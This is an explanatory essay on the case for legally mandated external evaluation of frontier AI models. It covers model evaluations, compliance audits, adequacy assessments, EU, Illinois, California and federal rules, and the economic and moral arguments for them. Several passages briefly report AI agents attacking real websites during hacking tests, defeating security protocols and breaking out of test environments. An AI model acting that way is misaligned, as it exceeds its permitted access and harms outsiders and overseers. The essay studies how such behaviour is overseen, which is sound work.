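# Justifying Mandatory External Evaluation of General-Purpose AI Models

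## What external evaluation of AI models is and what the law requires

In an external evaluation, people outside the company that developed an AI model examine the model or the company. They may test what the model can do, check whether the company followed its own safety rules, or judge whether those rules are good enough. So far, they have needed the company's consent to examine anything the public cannot see. The European Union, Illinois and California have passed laws on external evaluation, and members of the US Congress have drafted bills. The requirements in these laws and bills have similar names but differ considerably.

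### The models, and who tests them now

A general-purpose AI model is one trained on broad data so that it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into their products. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Because that level keeps rising, lawmakers use the computing power that went into training as a proxy for capability. The American laws set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ as posing "systemic risk". The developer, which the EU Act calls the provider, is the organisation that trains the model and makes it available.

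A developer's staff test a model while they build it and again before release. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, also test some models, as do private companies and non-profit organisations, including METR in California, which is among the best known. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes these evaluators as a new class of professionals who sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Demand for them grew in 2026 after AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent outside evaluation.

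*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives evaluators more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but their description of current practice is specific.

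They also propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an examination deserves. At level one, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level four, the evaluator could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best of today's work at level one and recommend level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They write that levels three and four are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. A legislature can therefore require an examination today, but it cannot yet require a very deep one.

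### Three kinds of external evaluation

An example can show how the kinds differ. Suppose a developer has a safety framework, meaning written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. In it, the developer promises to measure, before each release, how much the model helps an untrained person plan an attack with a pathogen, and to withhold the model if that help exceeds a stated level.

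In a model evaluation, outsiders test the model itself to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. They might run an uplift study, in which they give two groups of volunteers the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. They might also set the model a fixed list of problems (a benchmark) or try to get past its safeguards (red teaming). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists all three among the methods that the EU's guidance expects of developers. A strong result is good evidence that the model has an ability, but a weak result is less reliable evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to draw the ability out. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers should leave a safety margin for this "under-elicitation" under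 the EU's Code of Practice.

In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. The auditor works mainly from records and interviews and may never run the model. For example, the auditor might check whether the company carried out its pathogen test before every release, and whether anyone released a model that had exceeded the stated level. Illinois will require such an audit every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements, according to an article on Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' briefings.

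In an adequacy assessment, the evaluator judges whether the stated level was sensible in the first place, and whether the framework would be good enough if the developer followed it to the letter. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, would require such assessments of the very largest developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, gives the standard as risk mitigation "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". No test can determine whether a framework meets that standard. The evaluator would have to put some value on the model's benefits and weigh it against how likely and how large a catastrophe might be, and two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about the result.

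A developer can do well on one of these examinations and badly on another. A company can pass a compliance audit every year because its framework promises little, or fail one because it ignores an excellent framework. Outside testers can also find a dangerous ability in a model whose developer followed all its own rules, if nobody thought to write a rule about that ability.

Evidence for one kind of evaluation does not carry over to the others. CSET noted in 2025 that assessments of leading companies had found acceptable risk thresholds "almost universally undefined". If that is still true, it is a good argument for adequacy assessments or for having a legislature set the thresholds, but not for compliance audits, since an auditor cannot check a company against a threshold that does not exist. Proof that companies break their published commitments would support compliance audits. Proof that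 outside testers catch dangerous abilities that in-house teams miss would support model evaluation, but would not show whether yearly inspections of records are useful.

Objections to one kind of external evaluation also don't necessarily apply to the others. The fear that evaluators will leak a model's inner workings is a stronger objection to deep testing of the model than to an audit of meeting minutes and test logs. Doubt about whether the science of testing is mature enough is a reasonable objection to model evaluation and to any adequacy assessment that relies on test results, but it hardly applies to checking whether a company ran the tests it said it would run.

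Model evaluation also misses some risks. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk also comes from a company's computing hardware and management, and that a model the company uses only internally can cause harm. Tests of a released model will not show whether a thief could copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or who in the company has the authority to stop a launch. The paper's term "frontier AI auditing" covers both verifying a company's claims and judging its systems and practices against its policies, regulations and industry best practice. This combines all three kinds, so a reader who sees the word "audit" in the debate has to find out which part the speaker means.

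None of the three makes a developer act on the findings. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, says of testing that outsiders "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A law can attach consequences such as fines, published reports or emergency orders, and the existing texts differ on this too.

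### What each instrument requires

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | External evaluation required | Of whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None as such; the developer must evaluate the model, with or without outsiders | Developers of models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Model evaluation by outsiders, with exceptions | Developers that sign | Voluntary |
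| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit | Large frontier developers | Law; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None; the laws set rules for auditors | Auditors | Law; in stages from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Annual compliance audit; continuing adequacy assessment | Large developers; very large developers | Bill, under revision |

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. An in-house team can carry out the required evaluation. Under Recital 114, the passage of the Act's preamble that explains the duty, developers are to test their models, particularly before first placing them on the market, "through internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

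The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers started a year later and include the power to demand information, access to models and recalls. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The provisions on outside evaluators are in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to show developers one way of complying with the Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, run the tests that inform the decision to release a model, unless an exception applies. Under Measure 3.5, signatories commit to giving a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with few safety restrictions.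 They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings.

The Code is voluntary, but developers are under pressure to sign it. CSET explains that regulators will presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, while other developers must prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI voiced support in July 2025, and Meta announced that it would not sign. European law encourages external model evaluation but does not require it. Under the Code, signatories rather than outside assessors review whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them. They also set their own level of acceptable risk, and all of this is subject to the Commission's oversight.

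#### Illinois and California

Of these texts, Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first to impose a binding duty to undergo outside examination. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and Illinois added the audit. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later, a developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls every year. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

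The Illinois law lists topics that a developer's framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes a catastrophic risk, but the developer writes the content. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company respects its thresholds without asking whether they are too high. The Act also doesn't require anyone to let outsiders test a model. When a developer releases a new model, it must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessment, but for some models it may truthfully report that they took no part.

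On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to another article on Mondaq. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with the state's AI laws in California must register and meet independence rules. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers have one legal reason to hire an IVO. If someone later sues over harm from the model, the audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. According to the article, the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

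Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027. The registry should open the same year, though the Mondaq article gives both May 1 and December 1 as the date. The order refers to apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. It also assigns a group of experts to work on stronger rules, with recommendations due by mid-November.

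The state's Government Operations Agency delivered its recommendations on time in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16 and released by Newsom two days later. The report proposes that the state should replace companies in setting baseline safety standards, and that developers should undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, conduct ongoing assessments and give the regulator unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency.

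This would go further than Illinois did, because it combines model evaluation with a check against public standards. It would also let lawmakers and officials decide what is good enough, since the state would write the standard. The evaluator would mostly measure whether a developer has met it. The report is not binding. The legislature would have to pass new laws, and its members can introduce bills starting December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

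#### The US Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual independent compliance audit. Very large developers would also need that audit, and would have to retain a federally licensed IVO to continually assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. The IVO could demand unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Trahan's summary sets out no separate duty for the IVO to test the model itself, although it would have good reason to do so to find out whether safeguards work.

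The bill has made little formal progress. As of early September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was then pushing for a committee session to amend the bill and vote on it, and wanted to add language on the containment of models.

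On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, and Trahan's first summary named the Illinois law as one of its targets. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that stricter state laws would remain in force under the new version, though the full text had not been released by the end of November. The revision would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

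The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers. Anthropic has circulated a competing draft bill under which outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and their models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a stricter proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee. Her framework would keep the models it covers off the market until an independent audit has confirmed that they meet federal standards. Neither Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced makes an audit a condition of release.

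#### The international joint statement

Nearly 30 countries support an international joint statement in favour of independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry, as reported by Jefferson Public Radio. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could join with California and use their combined economic weight to get the largest companies to follow the statement's guidelines. But Matt O'Shaughnessy, a former State Department official now at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks an international framework will be very hard to build before the United States has a domestic one. The statement shows fairly broad political support, but it places no legal duty on any developer, and supporting independent evaluation in general still leaves a legislature to choose among testing, auditing and judging adequacy.

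### What a justification has to answer

Anyone who argues for a mandate, a legal duty to undergo external evaluation, should therefore first specify which kind of evaluation they mean. They then have to answer a series of questions, and later answers cannot make up for a weak early one.

The case for a mandate depends first on what the public stands to lose if developers alone decide how to test their models, and on whether the developers' own tests, voluntary outside testing or the threat of lawsuits would protect the public well enough. If they would not, the next question is whether outside evaluators find things that developers miss. It also matters who these evaluators are and who pays them, since an evaluator beholden to developers may be worse than none. Other considerations are the expense and delay a mandate would cause, and the claim that it would slow innovation or shelter the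 largest companies from competition. Developers will object that outsiders endanger trade secrets and security, and some will object on legal grounds. A legislature needs to resolve these questions before it can settle which developers and models the duty should cover, how deep the examination should go and how often it should take place.

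## Identifying the public's stake in how models are tested

Companies usually decide for themselves how thoroughly to test what they sell. Anyone who wants the law to override that decision for AI models has to show that other people have a stake in it. Four arguments for this come from economics. They describe how developers and their customers, each acting sensibly, could leave society worse off than necessary. Two more come from moral and political philosophy and concern what developers owe other people, whether or not a mandate would raise total welfare.

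### Harm to third parties

An externality is a cost that falls on people who didn't make the decision that caused it. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money, and the town downstream pays to clean its water. With AI, the third party might be a hospital whose network someone breaks into with a model's help. The hospital neither built nor bought the model and had no say in how much testing the model received.

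AI models have already harmed outsiders. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI policy that the Carnegie Endowment first published, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This year's attacks on business and government websites happened during tests, so the testing itself endangered outsiders. These incidents show that people uninvolved in the testing can be harmed, but they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

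An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might test too little. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost society $10 billion. An extra test and the repairs it prompts would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. The developer would bear at most $2 billion of the loss from an accident.

| Illustrative figures | Society as a whole | Developer alone |
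|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected saving from the test (0.5% of the loss) | $50 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the test | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result | Gain of $30 million | Loss of $10 million |

The developer does not run the test, even though society would gain from it. The developer could know all the risks and still make this choice, because $40 million of the expected saving would go to other people. Those people could in principle pay for the test jointly, but they are a large share of the population and don't know which of them the accident would hit. The threat of lawsuits doesn't fully correct the developer's incentive either, because victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss and a company can't pay out more than it has.

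Nobody knows the real numbers, which is the argument's weakest point. If the test cut the chance of an accident only from 1% to 0.9%, it would save society $10 million, half of what the test cost. If the developer ignored the result, the test would save nothing. The developer's own loss is also uncertain, since an accident could drive away customers and staff as well as bring lawsuits. If the developer expected to lose more than $4 billion in total, it would pay for the test without any law.

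The example also supports more testing, but not necessarily by outsiders, since a legislature could order the developer to run the test itself. However, a developer that expects to lose money on a test has a reason to run a cheap version, and people outside the company may not be able to tell the difference.

### What buyers and the public cannot see

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one side of a deal knows much more about the product than the other. George Akerlof set out the classic analysis in his 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars. In a version of his example with the prices scaled up, owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and buyers would value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on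 offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners of the better remaining cars leave the market, and the average value falls again. No cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

In AI, the hidden quality would be a model's reliability and security. A developer that spends heavily on testing cannot charge more for its model if customers can't distinguish it from a carelessly tested one. The developer therefore has less reason to spend the money, and careful developers lose business to careless ones.

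Soder and Oueslati (2025) wrote *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* to persuade the drafters of the EU Code of Practice to make outside assessment mandatory. They point out that a European car manufacturer can usually demand certificates from its suppliers, whereas a start-up that builds on a large company's model must often accept the company's terms or go without. If it accepts, it carries legal and reputational risks without independent information on how robust the model is. Brundage and colleagues add that insurers, investors and policymakers cannot check a developer's claims either. They doubt that publishing more would solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

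The comparison with used cars has limits. Customers can try a model before they commit, and they keep learning about it as they use it. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences help buyers in such markets. The market for AI also hasn't shrunk as his model would predict. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI agents, with rates below 10% in nearly every department, but they could have many reasons besides doubts about quality.

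A developer with a good model can voluntarily pay for an outside certificate, and buyers can draw their own conclusions about developers that have none. Buyers care mainly about what a model does for them, so a bank choosing a model for customer service has no special reason to pay more for one that is useless to bioterrorists. Buyers' ignorance is therefore a better argument for testing ordinary reliability than for testing catastrophic risk, where the information gap that matters is between the developer and the public.

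A developer may know less about its model than the information-asymmetry argument assumes. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, write that developers have limited insight into the internal mechanisms of their models. If neither the developer nor outsiders know whether a model has a dangerous ability, an evaluator can't learn this from the developer, and someone has to do new research. The asymmetry is clearer for facts about the company. A developer knows which tests it ran, which results it left out of its public report and who approved the release. Information asymmetry is therefore a stronger reason for compliance audits, which check such facts, than for model evaluation.

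### Safety knowledge that everyone can use

Research into how models fail has a different economic problem, because much of the safety knowledge it produces becomes a public good once published. One person's use of a public good, such as street lighting, leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. If one developer works out why agents break out of their test environments and publishes the finding, its rivals can fix the same fault in their own products.

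Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this research costs $20 million and would save each of five developers $6 million in expected losses. Together they would save $30 million by spending $20 million. A developer that did the work alone and shared the results would lose $14 million, so each waits for someone else to start. The public's savings would further widen the gap between the research's total benefit and what a single developer gains from it.

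Lawmakers also lack this knowledge. GovAI's report describes California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Developers have little commercial reason to produce evidence in the form legislatures need, particularly if it might lead to stricter rules.

The argument assumes that findings about one model apply to others, which is more likely for a testing method than for a particular test score. It also assumes that someone shares the findings. An evaluator who reports only to the developer, in confidence, adds little to common knowledge, though one who works for several developers may carry some of the lessons from one to the next. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. Sharing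 results would help build up methods as well as findings.

Governments usually address an undersupply of research by funding it, and they could pay public institutes or university laboratories to study models. Supporters of a mandate therefore have to explain why funding would not be enough. Their best answer is that even well-funded researchers cannot study a developer's unreleased models or internal records without its permission. That would justify requiring developers to give qualified researchers access, which might look quite different from an annual audit.

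### Pressure to release first

A developer that would like to test for longer may fear that a rival will use the time to take its customers. Imagine two developers that could each spend an extra month on testing. The month would save each of them $10 million in expected losses of its own. But if one waits while the other releases, $40 million in profit moves from the developer that waits to the one that doesn't. (These figures are illustrative too.)

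If both developers wait to release, each is $10 million better off. But a developer that expects its rival to wait can gain $40 million by releasing at once. If it expects its rival to release, waiting would leave it $30 million worse off. Releasing at once is the better choice either way, so both do it and neither gets the $10 million. A rule that made both wait would benefit both. An outside check would be useful because each developer would otherwise suspect the other of quietly cutting its tests short.

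Some evidence suggests that developers feel such pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that leaders of companies building frontier models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Executives might well ask for this because they are caught in a race that none of them can leave alone, but they might equally ask because rules would burden their smaller competitors more. Their statements therefore do not prove that they feel this pressure. Developers also have more to lose from delay when leads are narrow. According to The Decoder, American and Chinese models have traded the top position since early 2025, and in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead.

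The closeness of Chinese competitors is also the argument's weakest point. A rule ends the race only among the developers it binds. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he worries that China would gain an advantage. A national mandate could reach foreign developers that sell in the country, as European law does, but not those that stay out of its market. Competition can also push developers to test more, if customers value reliability and punish public failures. The strength of each effect remains an empirical question, and executives' speeches are weak evidence on it.

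### Risk without consent

In all the economic arguments, a mandate is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. People who argue from consent hold instead that exposing others to a serious risk needs a justification those others could accept, and that profit for the person creating the risk isn't enough. If someone fires a gun into the air over a crowd and the bullet lands harmlessly, most people would say that the shooter has still wronged the crowd. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside AI companies experience the benefits and risks of outcomes that they have "little ability to scrutinize or contest". For example, a person who has never used a chatbot could be a victim of an attack that a model made possible.

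The difference matters in practice when a test costs more than it saves. If the extra test in the earlier example cost $60 million instead of $20 million, it would save only $50 million, and an economist who looked only at the totals would reject it. Someone who argues from consent could still demand the test, on the ground that the developer should not decide for other people that their safety is too expensive.

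Taken literally, the principle would forbid ordinary activities such as driving and flying, since nobody asks permission from the pedestrians they drive past or the householders they fly over. A more defensible version relies on fairness. People can reasonably accept the risks of traffic because most of them gain from roads, and because states test drivers and many also inspect cars. An independent check is then one condition for allowing a few people to impose a risk on many others. This version is harder to apply, since it doesn't specify how large a risk must be to require a check, or how much the check may cost. A check also doesn't amount to consent, because even if an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, the people at risk have no vote on its release.

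It is also hard to say whom people could trust to test AI models. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That counts against leaving the testing to developers, but The Decoder reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Some of this distrust might extend to evaluators licensed by the government. It is therefore more careful to argue for testing that deserves trust because the evaluator is competent and independent, whether or not people come to trust it.

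### Private power over public affairs

Supporters of the accountability argument think AI developers should have to explain their decisions to the public or its representatives, even if all their decisions so far have been good. Brundage and colleagues write that AI systems inform decisions affecting billions of people every day. Developers choose what these systems will refuse to do, and under the EU Code of Practice they set their own level of acceptable risk. In a democracy, people whose decisions have such wide effects normally have to explain them.

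Residents who took part in Engaged California, a consultation the state opened to everyone in May 2026, put accountability for harm among their main concerns. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), one participant wanted the state to compel companies to "open up their black box". Participants volunteered, so their views may not represent those of other Californians.

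Politicians often value accountability for its results. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Jerry McNerney, the California senator who wrote SB 813, said evaluators would hold developers "accountable so that they create safe products". If safer products are the reason for accountability, the argument depends on whether evaluation makes products safer, and it adds little to the economic arguments. It is a separate argument only if the public has a claim to an explanation whether or not that makes products safer.

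Critics can reply that many private companies, from newspapers to supermarkets, affect public life and already answer to the public through general laws, courts and customers. Supporters have to show what sets AI developers apart, and the strongest grounds are the scale of the possible harm and the secrecy of the decisions. They also have to show that evaluation would make developers answer to the public. The public elects neither a developer's managers nor a private evaluator the developer hires. And a model released in California can harm people in Kenya, who have no vote in California or US federal elections.

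### How the purpose shapes the evaluation

Each argument points to a different sort of examination. The table sets out what someone who accepted only that argument would want.

| The public's stake | What the evaluation should cover | Who needs the results |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Severe risks to outsiders, as long as a test saves more than it costs | Whoever can change or stop the release |
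| Missing information | Reliability and safeguards, measured in the same way for every model | Customers, insurers and investors |
| Shared knowledge | Faults and test methods that are relevant to other models | Other developers, evaluators and researchers |
| Competitive pressure | Whether every rival has met the same minimum | The regulator and the rivals |
| Risk without consent | Whether the risk to outsiders stays within fair limits | The people at risk, or someone acting for them |
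| Private power | The developer's decisions and its reasons for them | The public and its representatives |

A compliance audit would be enough to enforce a common minimum among competitors if the law states what that minimum is. It would do much less for someone who argues from consent or accountability, who would want an adequacy assessment or standards written by a public body.

The public's interests conflict most over what to publish. Some results should stay secret to prevent harm, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would be useful to an attacker. Customers mostly need a clear verdict that they can compare across models, but researchers need the details. Citizens who want to hold developers accountable need to know the reasons behind a release, including the embarrassing ones, and not just that the auditor was satisfied.

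Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report and everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. This works well for preventing harm and reasonably well for informing customers. How well it serves accountability depends largely on who redacts the report. Under the Illinois law, the developer publishes the redacted copy, so it has some influence over what the public learns about its failings. If officials also hold the full text, they can at least check whether the cuts protect security rather than the company's reputation.

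Publication may also affect what evaluators find, because a company that expects every criticism to appear in the press has a reason to show evaluators as little as it can. A legislature that cares mainly about preventing accidents might therefore accept more secrecy in return for franker cooperation. That trade would sacrifice accountability, so it would defeat the purpose if accountability were the legislature's main concern.

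Limited budgets create another conflict, because the more time evaluators devote to rare catastrophes, the less they have for the everyday errors that matter to most customers. If legislators don't decide whom the evaluation is for, it will probably cover everything thinly.

### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe with any confidence, and some supporters of mandates argue that this uncertainty is itself a reason to act. They can appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. For AI, the argument would be that a catastrophe could be irreversible and evaluation costs little by comparison, so governments should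 require evaluation without waiting for proof of the danger.

A stronger version requires the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. This is nearly impossible with current testing methods, because they cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent and a strict regulator could always ask for one more test.

The main objection is that delay also does harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle rules out every course of action, including regulation, because each carries some risk. People could lose considerable benefits. The AI Index, as The Decoder reports it, documents productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development. Most Americans also think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. A patient who dies waiting for a useful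 drug has suffered irreversible harm too.

Delay can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose the extra test held up the release by a month, and the model would have brought its users $600 million of benefits a year. The lost month would cost them $50 million, as much as the test was expected to save. Society would then be worse off by the $20 million spent on the test.

This objection applies in full to Senator Cantwell's proposal for an audit before release, but barely applies to the yearly Illinois audit, which does not delay releases. Unlike a ban, evaluation also produces information that regulators can use to relax the rules if the danger turns out to be small.

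Precaution applies to the policy itself as well. GovAI's report describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench an ineffective policy, while a late one may leave society exposed. Tlaie and Farrell, who favour mandatory assessment, think that waiting also risks entrenchment, because opaque practices will be harder to reform once the industry has settled into them. A mandate with a fixed review date would partly address both concerns. Precaution can justify acting on incomplete evidence, but a mandate still needs evidence that it would reduce the risk. If outside evaluators find nothing that developers miss, it would add expense without making models safer.

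### What opinion surveys can show

Supporters of mandates often cite polls, and the one closest to the subject is from California. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of adults in the state agreed (57% strongly and 20% somewhat) that government should require AI developers to "test their most advanced systems for safety" and to set out in detail how they will prevent harm. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,601 adults in English and Spanish between June 27 and July 24, 2025, including an extra group of 101 people who had attended community college. The margin of error was 3.4 percentage points.

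That is solid support for government-required testing, but the statement combined two demands, so a respondent who cared only about the plan would have agreed too. It did not mention outside evaluators, and a law requiring developers to test their own models would have satisfied it. It also did not mention any cost or delay from the requirement. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, particularly when disagreeing would mean opposing safety.

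National polls have filled some of these gaps. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported and 9% opposed requiring companies to meet "independent safety standards" even if that slowed AI development. The question mentioned this trade-off, but it asked about independent standards rather than independent evaluators. Verasight (2026), another polling company, announced that 89% of Americans wanted companies to disclose the results of all their internal safety tests, but according to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, the question covered only tests of a company's "most powerful AI systems". The poll surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.8 points.

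Even a perfectly worded poll would not justify a mandate. Respondents can report what they want, but most cannot tell whether an audit would detect a dangerous model or what it would cost. In the same Verasight survey, 69% supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. If popularity were enough to justify required testing, it would also justify that policy, which many supporters of testing would reject.

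Surveys are still relevant to two of the arguments. They make it hard to claim that the public has quietly accepted the risks of AI on the developers' terms. Representatives can also use them to learn what their voters want explained. The Californian results are awkward for legislators who draft laws on catastrophic risk. When Klaus and colleagues asked which risks concerned people most, 72% chose intrusions on privacy and only 38% chose the use of AI to build or obtain chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The researchers could not say whether the lower figure reflected a considered judgement or less awareness of the danger.

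## Checking whether self-testing, voluntary testing or liability would be enough

Even if the public has a large stake in how developers test their models, a mandate would not be justified if something less intrusive protected the public equally well. Developers already test their own models, several invite outsiders to test them, and most of the largest publish safety frameworks. Victims can sue, insurers can set conditions, and government institutes can run tests. Each of these does some good, so the case for a mandate depends on the gaps that remain when all of them operate together.

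### Testing by the developer's own staff

A developer's employees know their model better than any outside assessor. They know what data went into it, can test it repeatedly during training, and can start fixing a fault on the day they find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, cites this knowledge in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) as a reason why outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it. Supporters of auditing generally agree, and dispute only whether internal testing is enough by itself.

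Their first reason for doubting self-testing is a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer that is trying to improve its models, move quickly and hold its market position while also deciding when its own product is too risky to release. Safety teams can be pressured to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. This can distort the results even if nobody lies, because testers choose how long to try, how many attempts to allow and which version of the model to use. A half-hearted test often misses a dangerous ability, so cutting corners tends to produce the result the company wants.

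Groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to suppress doubts and explain away warnings, would persist even if the safety staff had nothing to gain from a launch. If everyone on a team believes that an amateur trying to grow a pathogen would get stuck on laboratory technique, they may thoroughly test whether the model helps with technique but never test whether it helps with buying the ingredients, and giving the same people more time would not fix this.

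Companies can reply that they could separate the testers from the people who built the model. The Forum accepts that internal assessors can do open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the teams that normally assess the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that examines a company's risk management and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies routinely have one. Such a department could also do the checking required by the EU Code of Practice, under which signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether their management of systemic risk is adequate, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body.

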